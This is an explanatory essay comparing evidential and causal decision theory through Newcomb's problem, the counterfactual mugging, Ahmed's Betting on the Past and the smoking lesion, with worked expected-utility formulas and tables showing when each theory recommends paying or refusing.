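# Evidential decision theory and the counterfactual mugging

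## The two theories and the counterfactual mugging

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. Two of its leading accounts, evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT), agree about most everyday choices, so philosophers compare them largely through thought experiments. Many of these involve a being that has predicted what the agent will do. One example is the counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in his 2009 post *Counterfactual Mugging* on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning. A predictor tosses a coin, the coin lands tails, and the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have paid the agent $10,000, provided it expected the agent to hand over the $100 on tails. The case tests how a decision theory should treat possibilities that the agent already knows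 did not happen.

### Credence, utility and expected utility

A student is wondering whether to study for an exam. She wants to pass, and she also wants to have some fun. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, gives her case these numbers:

| | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
| She studies | utility 1, credence 0.9 | utility −8, credence 0.1 |
| She does not study | utility 5, credence 0.2 | utility −2, credence 0.8 |

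A utility is a number that represents how much the agent wants an outcome. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (certainty). The credences in the table are conditional, so 0.9 is how confident the student is that she will pass, supposing she studies. The conditional probability of A given B is the probability of both A and B divided by the probability of B, as long as the probability of B is not zero. If the student thinks it 50% likely that she will study, and 45% likely that she will study and pass, then her credence in passing given that she studies is 0.45 / 0.5, or 0.9.

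The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Studying has an expected utility of (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −8) = 0.1, and not studying has one of (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × −2) = −0.6, so she should study.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a flawed argument that the student should not study. She will either pass or fail, the argument goes, and studying is wasted effort in both cases. Not studying does have the higher utility in each column of the table, so it dominates studying, meaning that it does better in every state of the world. But studying makes passing much more likely, and an argument from dominance works only if the states are independent of the acts. EDT and CDT differ on what kind of independence this requires.

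### Good news and good effects

Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds that an agent should choose the act that would be the best news, meaning the act with the highest expected utility given the news that the agent performs it. Causal decision theory (CDT) holds that an agent should choose the act with the best expected effects, keeping fixed the probabilities of whatever the act cannot influence.

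The two theories agree about the student, because studying is a sign of a good outcome and also helps to bring it about. They disagree when an act is a sign of something it does not cause. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, when a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will be heads too, although it has no effect on the next toss. Acts can be evidence in the same way. Defenders of CDT think such evidence should carry no weight in a decision, because the point of acting is to produce good outcomes, not to collect signs of them. Defenders of EDT answer that an agent who picks the act with the highest news value is picking the act it finds most desirable, all things considered. They add that their theory does not need the notion of a cause, which has proved hard to define.

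### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case that made this disagreement famous, and the philosopher Robert Nozick brought it into print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Before the choice, a predictor with an excellent record forecast what the agent would do. If it forecast that the agent would take only the opaque box, it put the million inside; if it forecast that the agent would take both, it left the box empty. The agent knows all this but cannot see into the opaque box. (In Nozick's own version both boxes were opaque, as *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) notes; showing the $1,000 makes the case easier to explain and leaves its structure alone.)

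EDT recommends taking only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. CDT recommends taking both boxes, because the agent can no longer influence what the predictor did, and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone.

Each side finds its own answer obvious. One-boxers point out that almost everyone who took only the opaque box left with a million, while almost everyone who took both boxes left with a thousand. Two-boxers ask the agent to imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wishes the agent well. Whether the box was full or empty, the friend would advise taking both. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* reports that more than fifty years of debate have not produced a consensus.

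Nozick leaned towards taking both boxes, and supported the choice with a comparison. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them died of a hereditary disease that strikes in the middle thirties, and the gene for it also brings a tendency towards the scholarly life. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but choosing an academic career would be evidence that he carries the gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, because the son's career cannot change who his father was. He also warned that a clear case cannot by itself settle an unclear one, since whatever makes the first case clear may be a reason to decide the two differently.

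The public was also divided. Martin Gardner (1974), in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, printed Nozick's tally of the first 148 letters in which readers of *Scientific American* tried to resolve the puzzle. Eighty-nine would take only the opaque box, 37 would take both, and the other 22 proposed some way of cheating or rejected the set-up. The letter writers were not a representative sample, but their letters show that people other than philosophers give both answers.

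### The predictor's coin

In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses without knowing what the box holds, whereas in Nesov's case the agent knows the outcome before choosing. A predictor, which Nesov calls Omega, approaches the agent without warning, says that it has just tossed a fair coin and got tails, and therefore asks for $100. The agent's answer will affect nothing else. Omega adds that on heads it would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. When the coin lands heads, Omega never asks for the money, but it can still work out what the agent would do if asked. In Nesov's case, the probability p that Omega's forecast is right is 1.

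Since the predictor responds to what the agent is disposed to do, the payoffs depend on that disposition and on the coin:

| Agent's disposition if asked for $100 | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| To pay | gains $10,000 | loses $100 |
| To refuse | gains nothing | loses nothing |

By the time the agent hears of the game, the coin has already landed on the side where it is asked to pay, so it can only lose $100 or lose nothing. It could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed the other way. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the one-boxer gives up $1,000 and collects the million in the same course of events.

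Nesov added several stipulations, and each of them takes away an easy reason for paying or for refusing.

The predictor, Omega, is perfectly honest, and the agent knows it. Otherwise the natural response to a stranger who asks for $100 and tells a story about a coin would be to refuse, and we would learn nothing about decision theory from the refusal. Nesov's readers tested this stipulation. One replaced the $100 with the murder of fifteen people, and another replied that an agent who seems to face such a request has more likely gone mad than met an honest predictor. The suggested fix was to imagine a world in which the predictor is familiar and has a long record of keeping its word. Another reader invented "No-mega", a being that pays $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If such beings were as common as Omega, a general disposition to pay might earn nothing on balance. But the agent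 in Nesov's case has met Omega and knows its terms, so it doesn't have to guess which strange beings exist.

The agent also had no chance to commit to paying beforehand. Someone who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if they failed to pay the $100. After tails, paying would then be cheaper than refusing, and any theory would recommend it. Nesov rules this out by having the agent learn of the game only after the toss, so if paying is rational, it must be rational for an agent that never committed to it.

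The agent will also never meet the predictor again. In a repeated game, paying today could earn $10,000 on some later heads, so the $100 would be an ordinary investment. One reader proposed an everyday parallel, but it brings back this kind of motive for paying. While you are out, your neighbour Bob spends $100 of his own money on a lottery ticket for you. Only two tickets remain, and one of them wins $10,000. He picks the losing one and asks you to pay him back. Several readers thought that you should. Others replied that you have a long friendship with Bob to protect and good reason to encourage people to do you such favours. It is also unclear whether Bob would have kept a winning ticket from someone he thought unwilling to repay him. In the counterfactual mugging, the agent receives the $10,000 on heads only if the predictor expects it to pay on tails, and the parallel fails without a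 similar condition.

The last stipulation concerns the coin. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the world. If the predictor's coin worked like that, people much like the agent would collect $10,000 in the branches where it landed heads, and the agent might pay to benefit them. Nesov therefore supposes that the coin lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches, and that the agent does not care about the rest. Nobody the agent cares about then receives the $10,000 that heads would have brought.

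According to an explanation in the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*, a coin so nearly certain to land tails can still count as fair, because the odds need to be even only for the agent, before it learns the result. The predictor might know all along how the coin will land, and it might even ask for the $100 based on a toss due in a thousand years. But this knowledge must not influence its decision to offer the deal, because then the offer would be a clue to the result and the agent's even odds would be wrong.

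The same structure can arise without Omega. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that it treats as equivalent. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it. A second player who can predict how she behaves then estimates the probability that the card is high, and Alice loses more money the higher the estimate. When she draws a low card, showing it seems best because she then loses nothing. But if she is a player who shows her low cards, a hidden card must be high, so she can never keep a high card secret. Hiding a low card corresponds to handing over the $100, because she loses money in this deal for a benefit she would get only if she had drawn the high card.

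### Two intuitions

People who would pay reason from the moment before the toss. An even chance of winning $10,000 or losing $100 is worth $4,950 on average, and anyone offered those terms in advance would have agreed to them. They argue that only an accident of timing kept the agent from agreeing, and that this is a poor reason to act differently. A commenter called MBlume stated the principle that, for a rational agent, asking what it would do in a situation should be the same as asking what it would like to commit itself to doing there.

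Some of them appeal to regret instead. If the coin had landed heads and the predictor had said that it would have paid the agent had it not foreseen a refusal, the agent would wish it were the kind that pays. But this regret doesn't by itself show that the agent should pay. Another reader swapped the sums, so that the predictor gives $100 on heads to those who would pay $10,000 on tails. An agent who got nothing on heads would feel the same regret, yet nobody should accept that bet at even odds. The argument for paying has to rest on the odds and the amounts as they stood before the toss.

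People who would refuse to pay reason from the agent's current situation. The coin has landed tails, so paying loses $100 and cannot win the agent the $10,000. They can grant that it would have been wise to commit to paying before the toss, but this agent made no such commitment and now knows the result. Rational agents update by replacing their earlier credences with credences conditional on what they have learned. On this view, an agent who pays because the odds used to be even is acting on a credence of one half in heads when the right credence is zero. One doubter asked whether the agent should judge the choice by what it knew before the toss or by what it knows now, and thought the second "the most natural choice".

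## How evidential decision theory scores an act, and why the past can count

The standard form of evidential decision theory comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* appeared in 1965. Jeffrey's rule scores an act by the same conditional expected utility that compared studying with not studying in the exam case:

V(A) = Σ Pr(O | A) × u(O)

Pr(O | A) is the agent's credence in outcome O given act A, and u(O) is the utility of that outcome. V(A) is the act's news value. For the student, studying has a news value of 0.1 and not studying has a news value of −0.6.

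Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who has defended the theory at length, puts the rule in one sentence: do what you most want to learn that you will do. Here, wanting to learn something means that the news would be welcome, not that you are curious about it. A patient may be desperate to learn the result of a test and still dread one of the answers. If the student is almost sure that she will study, hearing that she won't would surprise her and might teach her something about herself, but neither effect adds to the news value, which depends only on her credences and utilities.

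An act also does not score higher for being likely. But the agent must give the act a probability above zero, because a conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero. In *Can you control the past?*, Joe Carlsmith lists as one of EDT's problems that a simple version has trouble with agents who start out certain of what they will do. In the cases below, the agent has not yet decided.

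### Learning an act and bringing it about

Melissa Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, distinguishes two ways of supposing that one performs an act. One can suppose it as something one learns or as something one brings about. Her example is a person who doesn't know how wealthy she is. If she supposes she learns that she has a Rolex instead of a Timex, she should become more confident that she is rich, since most people who buy Rolexes are rich. If she supposes she brings it about that she has the Rolex, she should become less confident that she is rich, because a Rolex costs far more and would leave her poorer.

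EDT scores an act by what the agent would expect on learning that it performs the act, and CDT by what the agent would expect on supposing that it brings the act about. If the agent is certain that a fact is causally independent of the act, supposing that it brings the act about doesn't change its credence in that fact, but learning that it performs the act still can.

The example works only because the person doesn't know how wealthy she is, since the evidence an act provides depends on what the agent already knows. If she had just read her bank statement, she would learn nothing more about her wealth from buying a watch, so EDT gives her no reason to buy a Rolex to find out that she is rich.

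Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, write the two theories in a form that shows exactly where they part. They divide the state of the world into factors K, which the act cannot causally influence, and factors C, which it can. Let E(A, K) be the utility the agent expects from act A if K holds, averaged over everything the act might then cause:

E(A, K) = Σ Pr(C | K and A) × u(K, C, A)

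The two theories then differ in a single term:

EDT: V(A) = Σ Pr(K | A) × E(A, K)

CDT: U(A) = Σ Pr(K) × E(A, K)

Both theories take full account of what the act may cause. But EDT weights each background state K by its probability given the act, while CDT uses its unconditional probability. For the student, K might include the difficulty of the exam the teacher has already written, and C might include how well she knows the material on the day. If her decision to study is no evidence about the exam, Pr(K | A) equals Pr(K) and the theories give studying the same score.

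The formulas also determine what kind of independence a dominance argument needs. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* explains that requiring the states to be probabilistically independent of the acts gives EDT, and requiring them to be causally independent gives CDT. Passing the exam depends on studying in both senses. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are causally independent of the agent's choice, but not probabilistically independent.

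### Newcomb's problem with an imperfect predictor

Suppose that the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. An agent who takes only the opaque box finds the million if the forecast was right. An agent who takes both finds it only if the forecast was wrong. With utility equal to dollars, the news values are:

V(one box) = p × 1,000,000

V(two boxes) = (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

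One box scores higher when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, which is to say when p is greater than 0.5005.

| Accuracy p | News value of one box | News value of two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $11,000 |

A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough, because the million is so much larger than the thousand. The statistician Radford Neal notes in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) that if the hidden prize were only ten times the visible one, p would have to exceed 0.55.

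For CDT, the predictor's accuracy makes no difference. Let q be the agent's credence that the million is in the box. Taking one box then scores 1,000,000q and taking both scores 1,000,000q + 1,000, so taking both scores $1,000 more whatever q is. Carlsmith objects that the agent shouldn't expect to receive these sums. If q is 1%, CDT scores taking one box at $10,000, although an agent who learns that it has taken one box should expect something close to a million. He thinks EDT has a strong point in its favour because it always scores an act by the utility the agent should expect, given that it performs the act.

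The calculation requires p to meet two conditions. First, it must hold for each choice separately, which a good overall record doesn't guarantee. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Fusco quotes, recalled that when he first met the problem he saw no mystery in a predictor who is right 90% of the time, because almost everyone will take both boxes and the predictor can forecast two boxes for everybody. But such a predictor is wrong about every one-boxer, so taking one box would be no evidence that the opaque box holds the million. Second, p must hold given everything else the agent knows. Neal makes it a condition of the problem that nothing the agent knows about itself, including the course of its own deliberation, should change its confidence that the forecast matches whichever act it chooses.

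None of this requires backward causation. A wet pavement is evidence that it rained earlier, though it didn't cause the rain. In Newcomb's problem, the agent's character and habits of thought influenced both yesterday's forecast and today's choice, so the choice is evidence about the forecast without affecting it. Boris Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, stipulates that no causation runs backwards in his version of the case, and with a 99% reliable forecast EDT's scores are still $990,000 and $11,000.

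Carlsmith is willing to say that the agent "controls" the past here, though he distinguishes this from changing it. One can change what is in a fridge by replacing the milk with juice. But if the fridge held milk at noon on Monday, nobody can make it the case on Friday that it held juice then. He thinks the agent can still decide which past will have been the real one all along. EDT does not depend on this way of talking, since its formula contains only credences and utilities.

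### Betting on the past

Some people dismiss Newcomb's problem as science fiction because it needs a predictor. Ahmed's case "Betting on the Past" needs only a bookmaker and an agent who believes in determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. In Ahmed's paper *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Billy writes a proposition P on a slip of paper and offers Suzie a choice between two bets on it. P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the world was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2 now.

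| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie is sure that past causes determine her choice. She also thinks that she is free in whatever sense makes it worth asking what she should do. Philosophers call this combination soft determinism. If she takes Bet 2, the past caused her to take it, so P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. Bet 2 has a news value of 1 and Bet 1 has a news value of −1, so EDT recommends Bet 2.

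CDT treats yesterday's state of the world as part of K. If q is Suzie's credence in P, her scores are:

U(Bet 1) = 10q − (1 − q) = 11q − 1

U(Bet 2) = q − 10(1 − q) = 11q − 10

Bet 1 scores $9 higher for every value of q. So CDT appears to recommend a bet Suzie knows she would lose over one she knows she would win.

Bet 1 scores so well because CDT gives weight to the outcome in which P is true and Suzie takes Bet 1 anyway. On David Lewis's widely used account of counterfactuals, if she had acted differently, the past would have been the same until shortly before her choice. In a deterministic world, that requires a small violation of the laws of nature. Ahmed argues that taking Bet 1 therefore amounts to staking $1 at ten to one that the laws are about to fail, when Suzie is certain that they aren't. He also argues that CDT can't leave the impossible outcomes out of the table, because Suzie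 gives P some credence before she decides, and CDT keeps that credence unchanged when it supposes that she takes Bet 1.

The difficulty remains without determinism. In Ahmed's second version, the past state matches the choice with a probability of only 80%. The first bet wins $3 on a mismatch and loses $1 on a match, for an average loss of 20 cents. The second wins $1 on a match and loses $3 on a mismatch, for an average gain of 20 cents. CDT still recommends the first bet, because that bet does better in each column of the table.

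### What Suzie is betting on

Ahmed reports that everyone he tried the original case on, in philosophy seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2, including supporters of CDT, who insisted that their theory must somehow agree. Kment shares the verdict. But Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, argues that the wording of the question accounts for much of this preference.

If the past causes Suzie to take Bet 2, she takes Bet 2. She can therefore make P false by taking Bet 1, so P is within her causal control and CDT recommends Bet 2, as everyone else does. Ahmed's own paper replaces this rough wording of P with a precise one. Suzie signals Bet 1 by raising her hand and Bet 2 by lowering it, and P is the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, determines that she lowers her hand.

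Schwarz thinks that the word "actual" reintroduces the ambiguity. His example is a bet on the claim that everything is as it actually is. If the claim is about whichever world turns out to be actual, it cannot be false, and betting on it looks like a sure win. If it describes this particular world in every detail, it would have been false had the agent done anything differently, including taking the other bet. Readers judge the bet on the first interpretation, but the calculation used against CDT relies on the second.

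Billy might also settle the bet by watching Suzie's hand. The payout would then depend on what she does with it, and CDT would recommend Bet 2 on ordinary causal grounds. To avoid these complications, Schwarz considers an agent who simply wants the world of 10,000 years ago to have been in a state that leads, under a certain system of laws, to the agent lowering its hand. The agent also enjoys raising its hand. Here CDT recommends raising the hand, and Schwarz is inclined to agree, though he says he has no strong intuition. The ancient state now looks to him like a prediction in Newcomb's problem, because it would be good news if that state had existed, but the agent can do nothing about it.

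If Schwarz is right, the cleaned-up case will divide people much as Newcomb's problem does, and Ahmed's near-unanimous poll counts for less than it seems to. But Schwarz concedes that a related case is harder for CDT. An agent has strong evidence for a deterministic theory of physics, wants only to speak the truth, and must either affirm the theory or deny it. Suppose that the past and the theory together entail that the agent affirms the theory. On Lewis's account, if the agent had denied it, the past would have been the same, so the theory would have been false and the denial true. By similar reasoning, denying the theory always scores at least as well in CDT as affirming it, however good the evidence for the theory. EDT avoids this problem as long as neither answer is evidence against the theory.

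Adam Elga, in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, turns this into a dilemma for anyone who wants to affirm well-supported laws and also to take both boxes in every problem like Newcomb's. Defenders of CDT have proposed several ways out. Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, suggest either adding impossible worlds to the account of counterfactuals or redescribing the decision so that the problem doesn't arise. Fusco denies that the agent has the same credences in both of Elga's problems, since learning the prizes can change how likely it thinks it is to perform each act. In Kment's proposal, the agent scores its options by EDT on the assumption that facts it cannot affect determine its choice, scores them by CDT on the opposite assumption, and averages the results, weighting each by how probable it finds the assumption.

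### The charge of managing the news

David Lewis, in his 1981 paper on causal decision theory, accused EDT of commending "an irrational policy of managing the news", meaning that it recommends acts because they give good news about matters outside the agent's control. He also said it "commends the ostrich as rational". J. Dmitri Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, spells out the complaint that EDT can favour an act that gives good news about the world even when that act makes the world worse than the alternatives would.

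The complaint rests on the dominance argument for taking both boxes: the choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, and both boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. A defender of EDT accepts these premises but rejects the conclusion, because the inference is valid only if the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and the contents of the opaque box are not.

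Betting on the Past challenges the principle behind the argument, that causal independence is always enough for a dominance argument. Bet 1 beats Bet 2 by $9 in both columns, and Suzie has no influence over events on a Christmas Day in the distant past, so anyone who accepts the principle should tell her to take Bet 1. Kment thinks that Newcomb's problem supports CDT, but he rejects the unrestricted principle and defends a narrower one. Schwarz's hesitation over the cleaned-up case shows that a causal theorist can also keep the principle and accept the result.

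Isaacs and Levinstein agree with Lewis that EDT tells agents to manage the news, but they think he chose the wrong example. They point to functional decision theory, on which an agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different output. An agent following this theory also takes one box, since the same procedure influences both the choice and the forecast. But the theory's formula has the same form as CDT's, with unconditional credences in whatever the procedure doesn't influence. Since an agent can take one box without weighing any news, taking one box doesn't prove that an agent is managing the news. Isaacs and Levinstein support the charge against EDT with their own case, Torture, in which a prisoner pays a dollar only for a better-looking signal.

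Carlsmith thinks the charge has something to it, but he also finds it puzzling. People manage the news all the time when they can influence what the news is about, as when someone works harder to get a promotion. When they can't influence it, their evidence is surprisingly hard to manipulate. Someone who is 70% confident that her candidate lost yesterday's election doesn't become less confident by refusing to open the newspaper, or by scribbling a victory headline across the front page. Ahmed, as Isaacs and Levinstein report, would reserve the ostrich comparison for agents who tamper with their own beliefs, for example by swallowing a pill that makes them think everything is wonderful. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because taking it is no evidence that everything is wonderful. (It does sometimes recommend paying to avoid information, but that is usually because of what the agent would later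 do with it.)

### The tickle defence

The charge that EDT manages the news applies only if the act would be news to the agent. Suppose someone wakes up with every clock broken and wonders whether to run to work. Carlsmith, who takes the example from Ahmed, thinks it plausible that EDT lets her run, even though most people who run to work are already late. Many of them run because they know they are late, and she doesn't know what time it is. Once she has taken account of her own reasons for running, including any vague sense of the hour, running gives her no further evidence about the time, so she wouldn't get better news by walking.

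The best-known case of this kind is the smoking lesion. Nearly everyone who smokes has a fatal lesion, and nearly everyone who doesn't smoke lacks it. The lesion causes people to smoke, not the other way around. The agent would enjoy smoking and very much wants not to have the lesion. Most people think the agent may as well smoke, since abstaining won't remove a lesion. EDT seems to imply that the agent should abstain, because smoking is strong evidence of having the lesion.

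Suppose, however, that the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to. The agent notices the desire, or "tickle", and at that moment receives the bad news. If, for example, 95% of the people who feel this desire have the lesion, whether or not they give in to it, then the agent should be 95% confident that it has the lesion before it decides anything. With T for the desire:

Pr(lesion | smokes and T) = Pr(lesion | abstains and T)

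Smoking no longer changes the probability that the agent has the lesion, so EDT ranks the acts as CDT does, and both recommend smoking. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, and it works for any influence on the choice that the agent notices and takes into account.

The tickle defence requires the agent to notice the influence. In a passage that Carlsmith cites, Ahmed describes the defence as assuming that everything that goes into the decision is "transparent" to the agent, but people often fail to see their own motives. Suppose that the lesion works by giving smoking a positive utility, and that the agent acts on its utilities without knowing what they are. It then feels no tickle that would give it evidence of the lesion before it decides. It would find out what it wants by deciding to smoke, and that would be evidence of the lesion, so EDT can recommend abstaining after all. Abram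 Demski has worked out an example of this sort. The researcher Paul Christiano replies that any decision procedure can produce a choice that looks bad when the agent is missing a critical fact. To Carlsmith, abstaining for this reason still seems a mistake that an agent should be able to avoid even with imperfect self-knowledge.

The defence could also prove too much. If an agent could always observe what drives its choice, its acts would never be evidence about K, and EDT would always agree with CDT. EDT would then take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Carlsmith thinks a theory that did so would lose most of its appeal. Neal blocks this result by stipulating that the prediction correlates with the choice even after the agent has taken account of its own inclinations, so no tickle can give the agent all the evidence that the act would. A real predictor might not be able to meet this condition,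 and the more easily people can read their own motives, the better the predictor would have to be.

### Trial runs with play money

In an argument Carlsmith takes from Gary Drescher, an agent can play Newcomb's problem with toy money as often as it likes before it plays for real. The opaque box is full whenever the agent takes only that box and empty whenever it takes both. The agent tries grabbing the second box at the last moment, following elaborate chains of reasoning, taking blows to the head and using hallucinogens, but the predictor is right every time. After enough rounds, the agent starts to feel as though it can decide what the opaque box contains. When it plays for real money, only two results seem available, a million for taking one box and a thousand for taking both.

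A two-boxer can watch all these rounds and remain unconvinced, because whenever the agent took one box, they could also have taken the thousand in the other. Carlsmith admits that he has no deep answer to this. But the trial runs give the agent a reason to take the correlation seriously as a guide to their own case, since it has held despite their attempts to break it and no longer rests only on other people's histories.

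They also require a remarkable predictor. Someone playing with toy money might take one box if the next sentence she thinks of has an odd number of letters. To predict her choice, the predictor would need a very detailed model of her mind. A predictor who relies on a rough personality profile would soon start to fail, even if it did well when real money gave people ordinary motives. Carlsmith agrees that the argument is weaker in that case, and that the correlation under the real incentives is ultimately what counts. Jeffrey's formula gives a correlation that holds only under those incentives the same weight as one that nobody can break.

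In the smoking lesion case, suppose that half of all people have the lesion, and that an agent can live one trial life after another, choosing each time whether to smoke. It abstains a million times in a row. If it is born without the lesion every time, its choices seem to control whether it has the lesion, despite the 50% base rate, and abstaining begins to look sensible. If it is born with the lesion about half the time, the correlation has broken down and abstaining gains it nothing. Carlsmith suspects that the correlation would break down, and that the same would happen in some versions of Newcomb's problem. A defender of EDT could use this to explain why taking one box can seem reasonable when giving up smoking doesn't, but the explanation relies on how robust a correlation is, which isn't part of the theory.

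### Ordinary predictors and near-perfect ones

In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Carlsmith cites, 31% favoured taking two boxes, 21% favoured taking one, and 47% gave some other answer. Intuitions seem to depend on the details. Carlsmith leans towards taking one box, but he is tempted to take both when the predictor is a long-dead great-grandfather who was right about 80% of the time and left the boxes in the attic.

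Neal, writing in August 2026, blames the stalemate on people discussing the problem without asking how the predictor works. He describes predictors that someone with enough money and "flexible ethical principles" could set up today. Such a predictor would sort people into categories, such as those with a college education and high blood pressure, and base its forecasts on what members of each category have chosen before. It would be far from perfect, but its accuracy would only need to exceed 0.5005 for the two theories to disagree. Neal thinks that once people see how such forecasts are made, they will agree that taking both boxes is the right choice.

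This appeal to intuition about a particular mechanism has some force, because a statistic about people with high blood pressure doesn't seem connected to one's own choice. But a committed evidentialist can accept the whole mechanism and still point to the table above, where one box is worth about $200,000 more than two at an accuracy of 0.6. Nozick assumed that everyone would take both boxes at 0.6. Neal thinks Nozick was wrong and that many people would take only one, so the concrete cases may not produce the agreement Neal hopes for. Neal also observes that the argument that one-boxers win more on average applies equally to predictors that are right 51% and 95% of the time.

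Neal argues that an almost perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts. The agent could not tell whether it was the real participant or the simulation, so he concludes that even CDT would recommend taking one box. On his account, CDT gives the right answer with both ordinary and almost perfect predictors, and EDT goes wrong only with the ordinary ones.

Neal's attention to mechanisms also shows how easily a supposed Newcomb problem can stop being one. In a vignette by Christopher Viger and two co-authors, an oracle named Cassandra is right 99% of the time. A single parent takes one box and wins the million. A graduate student in philosophy takes both and finds the opaque box empty, and the reader is meant to laugh at her. But Cassandra asked the student only whether she studied philosophy. As Neal points out, the student knows that nearly all philosophy students take both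 boxes, so she can work out that Cassandra left the opaque box empty, and her choice is then no evidence about its contents. For her the box might as well be transparent, and Neal notes that when both boxes are transparent, advocates of EDT and of CDT widely agree that she should take both.

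## After the coin has landed: why the theory refuses to pay

Someone who can see into both boxes learns nothing about the contents by choosing. The agent in the counterfactual mugging is in much the same position. The predictor asks for the $100 only on tails, so when the agent hears the request, its credence in heads falls from one half to zero.

Suppose that before the toss the predictor wrote down whether the agent would pay if asked, and that this forecast is right with probability p. After the request, the agent's credences and payoffs are these:

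| Coin and forecast | Credence, given that it pays | Credence, given that it refuses | Payoff if it pays | Payoff if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, "will pay" | 0 | 0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Heads, "will refuse" | 0 | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Tails, "will pay" | p | 1 − p | −$100 | $0 |
| Tails, "will refuse" | 1 − p | p | −$100 | $0 |

The two heads rows drop out of the calculation, which leaves:

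V(pay) = p × (−100) + (1 − p) × (−100) = −100

V(refuse) = (1 − p) × 0 + p × 0 = 0

EDT therefore tells the agent to refuse, however accurate the predictor is.

Learning that the coin landed tails doesn't weaken the correlation between the act and the forecast. If p is 0.99, the agent should still be 99% confident that the predictor expected it to pay, given that it pays, and only 1% confident of this, given that it refuses. But the predictor uses its forecast only on heads, so on tails both forecasts leave the agent with the same amount of money. Paying is still strong evidence that the agent would have won $10,000 if the coin had landed heads. This doesn't raise the news value of paying, because news value depends only on what the agent expects actually to happen, and the agent knows that the coin landed tails.

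### Causal decision theory gives the same answer

CDT also recommends refusing, since paying costs $100 and has no good effects. In Isaacs and Levinstein's formulas, the coin and the forecast both belong to K. The correlation enters EDT's calculation through Pr(K | A) and then cancels, because the payoffs on tails don't depend on the forecast. CDT uses Pr(K), so the correlation never enters its calculation.

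If the agent is even slightly unsure how the coin landed, EDT can recommend paying. CDT still recommends refusing, because paying cannot change the toss or the forecast.

### How much doubt would change the answer

In the original case, the agent can be sure the coin landed tails, because an honest predictor asks for money only on tails. Suppose instead that the predictor asks for the $100 whichever way the coin landed, and that the agent must answer before it is sure of the result. As before, if the coin landed heads, the predictor gives $10,000 to an agent it expected to pay.

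Let h be the agent's credence in heads. The toss was fair and the agent's choice is no evidence about it, so h is the same given either act. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who pays loses $100 for certain and receives $10,000 if the coin landed heads, while an agent who refuses gets nothing either way:

V(pay) = 10,000h − 100

V(refuse) = 0

Paying has the higher news value when 10,000h > 100, where h is the agent's credence in heads, so EDT recommends paying when that credence exceeds 1%.

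Suppose a friend who reports coin tosses correctly 98% of the time says the coin landed tails. The agent's credence in heads is then 2%, so paying scores +$100 and EDT recommends it. If the friend is right 99.5% of the time, the credence falls to 0.5%, so paying scores −$50 and EDT recommends refusing.

An imperfect predictor raises the threshold. It gives the prize on heads to a fraction p of those who pay, and mistakenly to a fraction 1 − p of those who refuse:

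V(pay) − V(refuse) = 10,000h(2p − 1) − 100

Paying is better when h is greater than 0.01 / (2p − 1).

| Predictor's accuracy p | Credence in heads above which EDT pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.99 | 1.02% |
| 0.9 | 1.25% |
| 0.75 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 5% |
| 0.51 | 50% |

The predictor's accuracy stops mattering after tails because the formula multiplies 2p − 1, which measures how strongly the act and the forecast are correlated, by h. When h is zero, only the $100 loss remains.

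CDT never recommends paying in this version. If q is the agent's credence that the predictor expected it to pay, paying scores 10,000hq − 100 and refusing scores 10,000hq, so refusing is $100 better for every value of h.

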